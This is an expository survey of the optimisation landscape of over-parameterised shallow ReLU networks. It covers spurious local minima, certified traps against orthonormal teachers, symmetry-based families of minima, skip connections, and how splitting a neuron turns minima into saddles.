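# Over-parameterisation and the optimisation landscape of shallow neural networks

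## What is being minimised, and when is a shallow network over-parameterised?

A shallow neural network has a single layer of hidden neurons between its input and its output. Each neuron computes a simple nonlinear function of the input, and the output is a weighted sum of the neurons' values. Training means adjusting the weights until a measure of error, the loss, is small. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

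The loss of such a network is a non-convex function of its weights, so it may have hollows and plateaus where a downhill walk stops before reaching the lowest point. A convex function is bowl-shaped and has no such traps. According to *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020), Minsky and Papert doubted that these traps were rare and conjectured that the problem would grow with the number of input variables. In practice, gradient descent often reaches the lowest possible loss, and does so more easily when the network is wide. Theorists have tried to explain this by studying the shape of the loss, by proving that gradient descent succeeds on very wide networks, by letting the number of neurons go to infinity, and by looking at moderate widths on data with special structure. These approaches do not all prove the same kind of result or define "over-parameterised"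 in the same way.

### The network and its loss

The network takes an input x with d coordinates and returns

f(x) = α · Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to m.

The width m is the number of hidden neurons. Neuron i has an input weight vector wᵢ with d coordinates and an output weight aᵢ, which is a single number. The function σ is the activation, and α is a fixed output scale that may depend on m. Most of this literature uses the ReLU activation, σ(z) = max{z, 0}. A ReLU neuron therefore outputs zero on one side of the hyperplane wᵢ·x = 0 and is linear on the other. Many formulations add a constant, the bias, inside the activation; appending a coordinate fixed at 1 to every input has the same effect. The letter θ stands for all m(d + 1) weights.

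Given n training examples (xⱼ, yⱼ), the empirical loss is half the average squared error:

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)².

The population loss replaces the average over examples with an expectation over the whole input distribution. Nobody can compute it in practice, but theorists like it because it keeps the non-convex geometry while removing the random effects of a finite sample, as Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) note in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*.

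Differentiating the empirical loss shows what moves a neuron:

∂L/∂aᵢ = (α/n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) σ(wᵢ·xⱼ)

∂L/∂wᵢ = (α aᵢ/n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ

For the ReLU, σ′ is 1 where the neuron is on and 0 where it is off, so only the examples that switch a neuron on contribute to its gradient. Gradient descent with step size η is the rule θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ). Gradient flow is its limit for infinitely small steps, the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Along the flow the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², so it never rises. The textbook guarantee for finite steps needs one global bound on how fast the gradient changes, and Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, points out that neural networks have no such bound.

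Two choices of the output scale α are common. With α = 1/√m, the neurons of a wide network barely move, so the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point, and a matrix called the neural tangent kernel governs its training. With α = 1/m, each neuron moves by an amount that does not shrink as m grows, and the analysis follows the distribution of neurons instead. A rough count shows why the distances differ. If all m neurons shift by a distance δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about α·m·δ. Changing the output by a fixed amount therefore needs δ of about 1/(αm), which is 1/√m when α = 1/√m and a constant when α = 1/m. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) makes this precise for smooth neurons that start at random with zero average output, showing that training becomes "lazy" whenever αm grows without bound, but need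 not at the critical scale α = 1/m.

### Minima, saddles and valleys

A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. A global minimum is a point with the lowest loss anywhere, and a local minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than at any point nearby. A saddle point is a stationary point from which the loss decreases in some direction. A spurious local minimum is a local minimum that is not global. It is strict if every other point nearby has higher loss, and flat if some have equal loss.

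The smallest possible ReLU network already has spurious minima. With one neuron, one example with x = 1 and y = 1, and α = 1, the loss is ½(a·σ(w) − 1)². Wherever w is negative, the neuron is off and the output is 0, so the loss is ½ and small changes to a or w don't affect it. Every such point is a spurious minimum, and gradient descent that starts there never moves.

A continuous path still leads from any point with negative w to a global minimum. Along it, a moves to 1 while w stays negative, and then w rises through zero to 1. The loss stays at ½ until w passes zero, then falls to 0 without ever rising. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) defines a spurious valley as a connected component of the set of weights with loss at most c, for some level c, that contains no global minimum. A landscape has no spurious valleys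 exactly when, from every point, some continuous path leads to a global minimum without the loss ever increasing. The one-neuron landscape therefore has none, although half of its plane consists of spurious minima, since the absence of spurious valleys rules out only strict spurious minima.

For ReLU networks that exclusion is weaker than it sounds, because multiplying wᵢ by a positive number and dividing aᵢ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. A minimum with active neurons therefore always has neighbours of equal loss and cannot be strict. Zimmermann and colleagues remove this redundancy by describing each neuron by its direction wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖ and its mass aᵢ‖wᵢ‖, which makes strictness a meaningful condition again.

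One more condition concerns slopes. A loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality with constant μ > 0 if

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ (L(θ) − L*) for all θ,

where L* is the lowest loss. The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimum, and far above the minimum it must be large. Under gradient flow the excess loss L − L* falls at least as fast as e^(−2μt). Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give the argument for finite steps in two lines. If β bounds how fast the gradient changes, a step of size 1/β lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β), and by the PL inequality this is at least μ/β times the excess. Each step therefore multiplies the excess by at most 1 − μ/β. Convexity plays no part: their example x² + 3 sin²(x) satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32, though its second derivative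 drops as low as −4. The one-neuron ReLU loss violates it, since the gradient is zero where the loss is ½, so for networks the inequality can hold at best on part of the weight space.

### Why the loss is not convex

Suppose the teacher, a fixed network that supplies the labels, has two ReLU neurons with weight vectors (1,0) and (0,1) and output weights 1, so it computes σ(x₁) + σ(x₂). The student, the network being trained, also has two neurons, with output weights fixed at 1 and α = 1. It matches the teacher when its weight vectors are (1,0) and (0,1) in either order, because the network sums the neurons' outputs. This gives two solutions with zero loss. If the loss were convex, it would also be zero at every point on the straight line between them.

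Halfway along that line both neurons are at (½,½), and the student computes 2σ((x₁ + x₂)/2), which equals σ(x₁ + x₂). At x = (1,−1) the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0. In general the two functions agree where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and differ by the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂| where the signs are opposite. For standard Gaussian inputs the population loss at the midpoint is ¼ − 1/(2π), about 0.09, compared with zero at both ends. The number of equivalent orderings grows factorially with the number of distinct neurons, so a solution with ten has 10! = 3,628,800.

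In over-parameterised models, the loss is generally not convex even close to a solution, because the global minima form curved sets. For a linear neuron with one input weight and one output weight, the loss ½(vw − 1)² is zero along the hyperbola vw = 1. The midpoint of any two distinct points on the same branch, however close together, has vw > 1 and therefore a positive loss. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, argue that this is the normal situation in over-parameterised models, and *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes that even local convexity cannot be the basis for analysing them.

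The PL inequality can hold even though the minima form a curve. For this loss, ½‖∇L‖² equals (v² + w²)·L, so the inequality holds with μ = r² everywhere outside a disc of radius r around the saddle point at the origin. Liu and colleagues similarly claim that, in general, a PL-type condition holds on most, but not all, of the weight space.

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, explain that the empirical squared loss is convex as a function of the network's outputs, and that non-convexity comes from the map from weights to functions. The average of two networks of width m is also a network, but in general it has width 2m, so a network of width m may not be able to represent it. Several theories of wide networks use the extra freedom that additional neurons provide.

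### Two meanings of over-parameterised

An over-parameterised network is wider than needed, judged against either its training set or a teacher network. In the first sense, the network is wide enough to fit n examples whatever their labels. Having m ≥ n neurons usually suffices, though some theorems count weights instead and require m(d + 1) to exceed n by some margin. In the second sense, a student with m neurons is over-parameterised when its teacher has k neurons and m > k. Zimmermann and colleagues use this second sense, with "matched" for m = k and "under-parameterised" for m < k. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) also defines its regimes by the relative width of student and teacher.

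A student network can be over-parameterised relative to the teacher without being over-parameterised relative to the data, and vice versa. Suppose the teacher has k = 2 neurons, the student has m = 4, the inputs have d = 10 coordinates and there are n = 10,000 examples. The student is over-parameterised relative to the teacher because two of its neurons can copy the teacher's and the other two can have output weight zero. But it is far too small to be over-parameterised relative to the data, since its 44 weights cannot fit 10,000 arbitrary labels.

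A student with m = 50 ReLU neurons can fit any labels on n = 20 examples if no two examples lie on the same line through the origin. It cannot equal a teacher with k = 100 neurons, no two of them parallel, because each neuron folds the function along one hyperplane and 50 neurons cannot produce 100 folds. The student's empirical loss can therefore reach zero while its population loss stays positive.

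If m ≥ k, the lowest population loss is zero, so a local minimum is spurious exactly when its loss is positive. If m < k, the lowest loss may be positive, so a positive loss does not show that a local minimum is spurious.

The width that counts as over-parameterised depends on the definition. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) use "mild over-parameterization" to mean a student network slightly wider than its teacher, and report that it appears to reduce bad minima drastically. The convergence proofs for very wide networks that Sun and colleagues survey often require a width polynomial in the number of training examples n, and at least of order n². For 10,000 examples, that is on the order of a hundred million neurons.

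### From a downhill path to a rate

Results about training also differ in strength. The weakest guarantee only that the landscape has no spurious valleys, meaning that from every starting point some path leads to a global minimum without raising the loss. Gradient descent may not follow such a path, as in the one-neuron example, where it never leaves its starting point even though such a path begins there.

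A stronger kind of landscape theorem excludes all spurious local minima, including flat ones. (It is not stronger in every case, because a valley that runs off to infinity may contain no minimum.) If such a theorem holds, an algorithm that settles at a local minimum has solved the problem, but it may never settle. Sun and colleagues give the example of the loss (uvw − 1)², which has no spurious minima. Along the points (−1/t, √t, 1/t), the weights diverge as t grows and the loss falls towards 1, although its minimum is 0. Saddle points are another obstacle, because the standard proofs that noisy gradient descent escapes them require a direction of clearly negative curvature, and networks can have flatter saddles without one. Escaping saddles of fourth or higher order is NP-hard in general.

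Convergence theorems concern the algorithm itself, and show that gradient descent or gradient flow, started in a specified way, ends at a global minimum. Sun observes that a loss that keeps decreasing and cannot go below zero always converges to some value, but that this may be any value, and that the classical theorems guarantee only that the gradient tends to zero. A proof may cover every starting point or hold only with high probability over random ones. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) proves that if the flow converges for an infinitely wide model, its limit is a global minimum, but the paper does not prove that the flow converges.

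The strongest results also give a convergence rate, which states how many steps bring the loss within ε of its minimum and how that number depends on n, m, d and the data. The PL inequality gives such a rate directly, provided it holds with a usable μ along the whole training trajectory.

The absence of bad minima does not guarantee such a rate. Shamir (2018) proved this in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, using a chain of ℓ layers, each a single number, so that the network multiplies its input by w₁w₂⋯wℓ. Training it to output −1 on the input 1 means minimising ½(w₁w₂⋯wℓ + 1)². This loss has no spurious local minima at any depth, but its derivative with respect to one weight contains the product of all the others. Standard Gaussian starting weights each have a mean absolute value below 0.8, so the mean absolute value of the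 product of fifty is below 0.8⁵⁰, about 0.000014. Shamir shows that the gradient stays exponentially small within a bounded distance of the start, so with probability exponentially close to 1, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in ℓ to come within a fixed margin of the minimum.

Starting every weight near 1 does not help, because the product begins near +1 and must pass through zero to reach −1. In a run with seven layers, all the weights shrink together at first, so the product and the gradients fall close to zero. After a long plateau, one weight turns negative, the others begin to grow, and the loss drops quickly. Shamir also shows that a number of steps exponential in ℓ, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, is enough, which nearly matches the lower bound. Experiments with 25 × 25 matrices, at depths from two to eight, suggest that the slowdown can also occur beyond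 the scalar case.

The theorem does not imply that shallow networks train slowly, because this slowdown comes from depth and a shallow network's depth is fixed. It does show that a benign landscape does not imply fast training, and Petit and colleagues cite it as a case where a benign landscape brings no uniform convergence guarantee.

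## Do shallow networks have bad local minima, and do a few extra neurons help?

The spurious minima of the one-neuron network arise because the neuron is off for the only training example. Gaussian inputs remove this cause, since every neuron with a non-zero weight vector is on for half of them. But even when the teacher has k neurons with orthonormal weight vectors (length 1 and at right angles to one another), bad minima remain, and gradient descent often ends in them.

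In this setting the student computes Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) with m neurons and the teacher computes Σⱼ σ(vⱼ·x) with k neurons. All output weights are 1, the input has d ≥ k coordinates, and the quantity to minimise is the population loss. Rotating the inputs changes nothing essential, so vⱼ can be the j-th coordinate vector, and the teacher becomes σ(x₁) + … + σ(x_k). The expectation has a closed form. For two weight vectors w and v at an angle θ,

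E[σ(w·x) σ(v·x)] = (‖w‖‖v‖ / 2π) · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

so the loss is an explicit function of lengths and angles.

### Proving that a trap exists

There is no known formula for the stationary points of this loss in general, so Safran and Shamir let gradient descent find candidates and then had a computer certify them. Gradient descent stops where the gradient is tiny but not exactly zero, and such a point need not be near a minimum. The certificate therefore uses three numbers: an upper bound ε on the length of the gradient, a lower bound λ > 0 on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), and an upper bound B on the third derivative nearby. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

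−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, this is positive at a radius slightly above 2ε/λ. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of that radius than at its centre, so the lowest point in the ball lies strictly inside it and is a local minimum. The loss changes little over so short a distance, so this minimum is not global if the loss at the centre is well above zero. The program computes the bounds with guaranteed precision to exclude rounding errors. For k = m = 6, the smallest eigenvalue is at least 0.0047, the local minimum lies within about 10⁻⁷ of the candidate, and its loss is at least 0.025.

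The theorem covers m = k for every k from 6 to 20, and m = k + 1 for k = 8 and for k from 10 to 19. In smaller networks, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum. The bad local minima also exist in higher input dimensions, where the extra coordinates of every weight vector are zero. When d is large, they exist for nearly all teachers with random Gaussian weights, because random vectors in high dimension are almost orthogonal and almost equal in length.

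To find out how often training ends in such a trap, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of widths up to 20. These are the shares of runs that ended at a certified spurious minimum:

| Teacher width k | m = k | m = k + 1 | m = k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | none |
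| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |

One extra neuron helps a great deal, but less and less as the teacher grows.

### The shape of the traps

In the bad local minimum for k = 6, five student neurons nearly match their teacher neurons. Each has weight 0.99 on its own coordinate, 0.31 on the first coordinate and −0.05 on each of the other four. The remaining neuron should point along the first coordinate, but its weight is −0.60 there and 0.22 on each of the others. The 36 weights therefore take only five different values.

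Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, explain this pattern through symmetry. The student's weights form a matrix with one row per neuron. At the global minimum this is the identity matrix, which stays the same under any permutation applied to both its rows and its columns. For k = 6 there are 720 such permutations. The trap stays the same only under the 120 that leave the misdirected neuron in place. No group of permutations lies strictly between these two groups, so the trap has lost as little of the teacher's symmetry as it could.

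In 100 runs of stochastic gradient descent with k = 20, all the approximate stationary points had block patterns of this kind. Less symmetric teachers gave correspondingly less symmetric patterns, and smoother activations gave the same patterns as the ReLU. But the symmetry faded when Arjevani and Field drew inputs uniformly from an interval and shifted that interval away from zero. They had no proof of why minima tend to be so symmetric.

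Symmetry also makes it possible to compute the bad minima, because the number of distinct weights stays fixed as k grows. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used this to write the weights and the loss as power series in 1/√k, for m = k = d. In the family with one flipped neuron, that neuron's weight on its own coordinate tends to −1, while each of the others gains a weight of about 2/k on the same coordinate. When they treated the dimension as a continuous variable, this family changed from saddle points to minima at about 5.71, consistent with the first certified bad minimum at k = 6.

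### How the other neurons hold a flipped neuron in place

The extra weight of 2/k explains why the flipped neuron does not turn round. When x₁ < 0, the teacher's first neuron is off, but the flipped student neuron wrongly outputs |x₁|. About half of the other student neurons are on, and each outputs 2|x₁|/k too little because of its extra weight on the first coordinate. Together they subtract about |x₁|, so the error nearly cancels. When x₁ > 0, the flipped neuron is off although the teacher's first neuron outputs x₁, and the other student neurons together add about x₁.

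The flipped neuron learns only from the inputs that activate it, and the errors on those inputs nearly average out, so there is almost no gradient to turn it. Correcting the directions of the other neurons would bring back the original error.

The cancellation is imperfect because the number of active neurons varies from input to input. This variation alone would leave a loss of about 1/(2k), but small adjustments to the remaining weights reduce it to (½ − 2/π²)/k, or about 0.30/k. The leading term is 0.59/k with two flipped neurons and 0.89/k with three, so each flipped neuron adds about 0.30/k. Reordering the neurons also produces many copies of each bad minimum. For k = 17, there are 17 times as many minima with one flipped neuron as global minima, 136 times as many with two, and 680 times as many with three.

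There are also minima in which most of the neurons are flipped. As k grows, their loss tends to ½ − 1/π, about 0.18, rather than to zero. Gradient descent from standard random starts does not find them, and *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) calls them *hidden minima*. A low starting loss does not explain this when m = k = d, since *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2022) shows that the expected loss at the start is at least 0.36k, far above 0.18.

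### Replacing the weights by overlaps

Jie Huang, Bruno Loureiro and Stefano Sarao Mannelli reach the same families by another route in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. For a Gaussian input, the numbers wᵢ·x and vⱼ·x are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their joint distribution depends only on their covariances, which are the overlaps

Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ and Rᵢⱼ = wᵢ·vⱼ,

together with the fixed overlaps among the teacher's neurons. (The paper also divides by d, because its weight vectors have length of order √d.) The population loss is therefore a function of Q and R alone. Under gradient flow, the rate at which each overlap changes is also a function of Q and R, so the overlaps obey a closed system of differential equations. A student with 18 neurons and 784 input coordinates has 14,112 input weights, but against a 17-neuron teacher it has only 477 distinct overlaps,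 and that number does not grow with d.

At a minimum all these rates must be zero. To solve the resulting equations, Huang and colleagues assume the block pattern seen in their runs. It divides the student neurons into k₁ anti-aligned neurons, which have negative overlap with their own teacher neurons, and the remaining aligned ones. All overlaps of the same type within a block are equal. For m = k this leaves 11 equations in 11 unknowns, which they solve by Newton's method for each k₁. The final losses of 10,000 simulated runs cluster at separate levels that match the predicted losses. With finite input dimensions of 196, 392 and 784, the clusters are broader but still centred on the predicted values. Although the runs support the block pattern, it remains an assumption, so the calculation does not prove that every minimum belongs to one of these families.

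### What one or two extra neurons change

For a teacher with 17 neurons, Huang and colleagues counted where 10,000 random starts ended:

| Anti-aligned neurons k₁ | m = 17 | m = 18 | m = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |

These rows leave out about 19% of the runs at width 18, and some runs at that width ended with five or six anti-aligned neurons. With the extra neuron, no runs end in the k₁ = 1 family, while slightly more than before end in the k₁ = 4 family. According to Huang and colleagues, the extra neuron in the surviving traps has non-zero overlaps with the others and takes part in the compensation, so these are not old traps with a silent neuron added. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) prove in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization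 on the Optimization Landscape* that splitting a neuron in an old trap creates a path to lower loss, under a condition on the neurons' lengths.

Huang and colleagues conclude that one extra neuron eliminates the family with k₁ = 1, since they also found no stable solution of its equations. But Arjevani and Field proved in a 2022 paper that the family with one broken teacher direction still consists of minima at m = k + 1 and turns into saddle points only at m = k + 2. The local minimum that Safran and Shamir certified for k = 8 and m = 9 has this form, with two student neurons sharing the broken direction and both pointing partly away from it. A failed numerical search does not prove that no solution exists. The family probably remains at width 18, with a region of attraction too small for 10,000 starts to hit. This fits Arjevani and Field's analysis, in which the minimum at m = k + 1 is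 close to losing its stability and its region of attraction shrinks quickly as it nears that loss.

The success rates are less certain than the table suggests. A second table in the same paper, also based on 10,000 starts, gives 13.25%, 64.18% and 77.50% for plain gradient descent at widths 17, 18 and 19. A third, in the appendix, gives 13.18% and 57.50% for the first two. Huang and colleagues do not explain the differences. The appendix classes 5.62% of the runs at width 18 as having reached no minimum, and adding these to the 57.50% gives 63.1%, close to the second table's figure. Different treatment of unfinished runs could account for most of the spread at that width. At width 19 the gap is 22 percentage points, which the appendix does not explain. The second table gives 99.48% at width 19 when the output weights are also trained, so the lower figure may be due more to slow runs hitting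 the step limit than to traps. Whichever table is right, the paper's claim that one extra neuron sends nearly all runs to zero loss is too strong, because about 36–43% of the runs at width 18 do not get there.

Two further experiments support the compensation mechanism. When Huang and colleagues forced the student's weight vectors to stay orthonormal, the aligned neurons could no longer lean, and the separate loss levels disappeared. But training did not improve, and at m = k = 17 the runs ended at a high loss without recovering the teacher. In a few runs with the error function as activation, no anti-aligned neurons appeared. This activation satisfies σ(−z) = −σ(z), so a flipped neuron outputs exactly the negative of the correct value, which is not true of a ReLU neuron.

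### A trap that survives any width, and a way to remove it

Extra neurons do not always help. Zimmermann and colleagues consider two-dimensional inputs and a teacher with three unit-length neurons at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. They prove that the population loss has a spurious local minimum with positive output weights at every student width m ≥ 3. For m = 3 they certify it much as Safran and Shamir did. For larger m they replace one student neuron with several copies that point in the same direction and share its mass, and the point remains a local minimum. In two dimensions, the student has at most 2k distinct directions at any stationary point with positive output weights, however wide it is, so extra neurons can add few new directions.

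The same paper shows how to remove such traps in a plane. A ReLU neuron splits into an even half and a linear half:

σ(z) = ½|z| + ½z.

The population loss splits in the same way, into the loss the two networks would have with activation ½|z| and one eighth of the squared distance between the student's summed weight vectors (each multiplied by its output weight) and the teacher's. A flipped neuron has the correct even part but the wrong linear part. In Safran and Shamir's bad local minimum for k = 6, the student's weight vectors add up to about (0.94, 1.01, …, 1.01) and the teacher's to (1, 1, …, 1), so the linear part contributes only about 0.0005 to the total loss of 0.025. The other neurons have leaned to correct the linear part, which makes their own even parts less accurate.

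A learned linear skip connection, which adds a term b·x to the student's output, can supply the linear half. Since σ(−x₁) + x₁ = σ(x₁), a flipped neuron with the right skip gives the correct output, and the other neurons don't have to tilt to compensate. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that with such a skip, every local minimum with non-negative output weights has zero loss if m ≥ k, the teacher's output weights are positive, and its weight vectors all lie in one plane.

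The proof first uses the skip connection to absorb the linear part, leaving only the activation ½|z|. This activation does not distinguish w from −w, so each neuron acts as a line through the origin. At a minimum with positive loss, the student's neurons would have to lie in the teacher's plane, with exactly one teacher line between any two neighbouring student lines. That is impossible if m > k. If m = k, the proof constructs a direction along which the loss curves downwards, so the point is not a minimum. The proofs are checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The authors conjecture that the result holds without the restriction to a plane. An orthonormal teacher with three or more neurons does not fit in a plane, so the theorem does not yet cover the bad local minima that Safran and Shamir found.

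All these results assume Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels from a small ReLU teacher, and nearly all concern the population loss rather than a finite training set. Apart from the planar results, they assume an orthonormal teacher or one close to it, and most fix the output weights at 1. The theorems describe particular minima, or all minima of a restricted kind, and none guarantees that gradient descent reaches zero loss. The success rates are for random starts with teachers of at most 20 neurons. With one extra neuron, the share of stuck runs rose steeply with teacher size, so two extra neurons may not be enough for a much larger teacher.

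## How do extra neurons turn a bad minimum into a saddle point?

In Safran and Shamir's experiments, adding one neuron removed most of the bad minima that gradient descent had been reaching, and with two extra neurons gradient descent found none. But a wider network can still compute every function that the narrower one could, including the function at each bad minimum. The wider network therefore still has points with the same loss as each bad minimum, and the extra neurons help only if the loss now decreases in some direction from those points.

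### One stationary point becomes a line

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, worked out what happens to such a point. Take a stationary point of a narrow network and pick a neuron with input weights w and a non-zero output weight a. Replace it by two copies that both keep w, and give them the output weights λa and (1−λ)a. Together they compute

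λa σ(w·x) + (1−λ)a σ(w·x) = a σ(w·x),

so neither the function nor the loss changes. This is neuron splitting. The share λ may be any real number, including a negative one.

The gradient also stays zero. Let eⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ be the error on example j. The gradient for an output weight depends only on w and the errors, which haven't changed, so it is still zero. The gradient for an input weight vector is, up to a constant, the neuron's output weight times Σⱼ eⱼσ′(w·xⱼ)xⱼ. This sum is zero because the original neuron had zero gradient and a ≠ 0, so every copy has zero gradient whatever its share. One stationary point of the narrow network therefore becomes a line of stationary points in the wider one, with one point for each λ. Splitting the neuron into c copies, with shares λ₁, …, λ_c that sum to 1, gives a flat set of dimension c − 1.

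### The second-order test

Since the gradient vanishes all along this set, the curvature decides whether a point on it is a minimum. Suppose copy i moves from w to w + uᵢ while the output weights stay put. With output scale α = 1, the network's output at x changes by

a σ′(w·x) (Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ)·x + ½ a σ″(w·x) Σᵢ λᵢ(uᵢ·x)²,

plus smaller terms. Now choose the moves so that Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ = 0. The first term disappears, which a single neuron could never achieve by moving. What remains is of second order, so its square is of fourth order and negligible, and the loss changes by

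½ Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢᵀHuᵢ, with H = (a/n) Σⱼ eⱼ σ″(w·xⱼ) xⱼxⱼᵀ.

Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call the d × d matrix H the neuron's inner Hessian. The full matrix of second derivatives with respect to w is the sum of H and (a²/n) Σⱼ σ′(w·xⱼ)² xⱼxⱼᵀ, which never has a negative eigenvalue. At a minimum of the narrow network, the sum has no negative eigenvalues either, but H alone may have some. Splitting the neuron matters because moving its copies in opposite directions cancels the other part and leaves only H.

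Suppose H is positive definite, meaning that uᵀHu > 0 for every non-zero u. With equal shares λ = (½, ½), the condition forces u₂ = −u₁, and Σᵢ λᵢuᵢᵀHuᵢ equals u₁ᵀHu₁, which is positive, so these moves raise the loss. With λ = (2, −1), the condition becomes u₂ = 2u₁, and the sum is 2u₁ᵀHu₁ − 4u₁ᵀHu₁ = −2u₁ᵀHu₁, which is negative, so the point is a saddle. The two points have the same function and loss, and differ only in how the output weight is divided.

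For two copies in general, the moves u₁ = (1−λ)v and u₂ = −λv satisfy the condition and give λ(1−λ)vᵀHv. The sign of λ(1−λ) therefore settles the matter, which is Fukumizu and Amari's theorem:

| Inner Hessian H | λ between 0 and 1 | λ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| positive definite | local minimum | saddle |
| negative definite | saddle | local minimum |
| eigenvalues of both signs | saddle | saddle |

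At λ = 0 or λ = 1, one copy has output weight zero, and the point is a saddle in all three cases. We can rotate that copy's input weights without changing the network's output, and then giving it a small output weight of the right sign lowers the loss.

So adding neurons can preserve a bad minimum as well as turn it into a saddle. Fukumizu and Amari confirmed this numerically with one input, no bias and logistic neurons, where H is a single number and so cannot have both signs. They trained a one-neuron network on 100 examples, split its neuron into equal halves and tried a million small random displacements of the weights, all of which raised the loss. They also started a three-neuron network near a minimum inherited from a smaller network and updated it on one example at a time. The error barely changed for about 50,000 passes through the data and then fell steeply. They attribute the fall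 to noise from the single-example updates, which pushes the weights at random along the segment of minima until they reach the saddles on the same line.

### Any number of copies

Ding and colleagues extend the classification to any number of copies and any twice continuously differentiable activation, starting from a local minimum of the narrow network where the loss is non-zero. If H is positive definite, the split point is a minimum exactly when all the shares are positive. If H is negative definite, the split point is a minimum exactly when one share is positive and all the others are negative. If H has eigenvalues of both signs, every split point is a saddle. Unlike Fukumizu and Amari, they do not require the narrow minimum to curve upwards in every direction. In the proof, they compare each nearby wide network with a narrow one in which a single neuron replaces the copies, taking the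 weighted average of their input weights and the sum of their output weights, and show that the wide network's loss is no lower.

When H is not zero but has some zero eigenvalues, every choice of shares that fits neither of the two patterns above is still guaranteed to give a saddle. With two copies, the only such choices are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so these choices form more than isolated points only when there are three or more copies. For example, take the shares (1, 1, −1). The loss falls if the copies move by 1, 1 and 2 units along a direction in which H is positive, because the squared movements weighted by the shares sum to 1 + 1 − 4 = −2. It also falls if they move by 1, −1 and 0 units along a direction in which H is negative, because the weighted sum is then +2.

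Splitting a neuron at a saddle gives only saddles, because the copies can move together exactly as the original neuron would have, so the wider network can follow the same downhill path. Splitting a neuron at a minimum gives either a mixture of minima and saddles or only saddles, except in degenerate cases. For example, if small changes to w leave the neuron's output unchanged on every training example, every split point is again a minimum.

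### Why ReLU networks behave differently on finite data

A ReLU has σ″ = 0 everywhere except at its kink, so H vanishes unless a training example lies exactly on the neuron's fold, the hyperplane w·x = 0. If we split a neuron into equal halves and tilt them in opposite directions, the tilts cancel wherever both copies are active, and neither copy contributes where both are inactive. The output changes only in the thin wedge between the two new folds. If no training example lies on the original fold, a small enough tilt leaves none inside the wedge.

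*Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2024) shows which stationary points are local minima in networks with one output. A point is stationary if the loss does not slope downwards in any direction, a definition that also works at kinks. A stationary point is not a local minimum exactly when it contains an "escape neuron", a neuron with zero output weight that could lower the loss if its input weights changed direction and its output weight moved away from zero.

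If the minimum lies away from all kinks, every split point is therefore still a local minimum, however the copies divide the output weight. This changes only if a training example lies on the neuron's fold and the loss rises as the neuron tilts. The point then remains a minimum if every copy's share is positive and becomes a saddle if a share is zero. A negative share reverses the slope, so the point is no longer stationary and gradient descent can leave it immediately. With smooth activations, by contrast, splitting always preserves stationarity and can turn a whole set of inherited points into saddles.

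With Gaussian inputs and the population loss, some inputs always fall inside the wedge, however thin it is. Because the ReLU is convex, the two tilted halves together output slightly more there than the original neuron. Splitting therefore lowers the loss if the student's output was too small near the fold, and raises it if the output was too large. In this setting the inner Hessian is no longer zero, and it measures the student's error on the fold.

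### Traps of the orthonormal teacher

Safran and colleagues apply this to the bad minima of the previous section. The output weights there are fixed, so splitting a neuron replaces its weight vector w with βw and (1−β)w, where β is between 0 and 1. For a ReLU student with Gaussian inputs, the second derivative of the loss with respect to one neuron's weights is ½I plus that neuron's inner Hessian, where I is the identity matrix. If the inner Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, splitting that neuron turns the minimum into a saddle for every such β.

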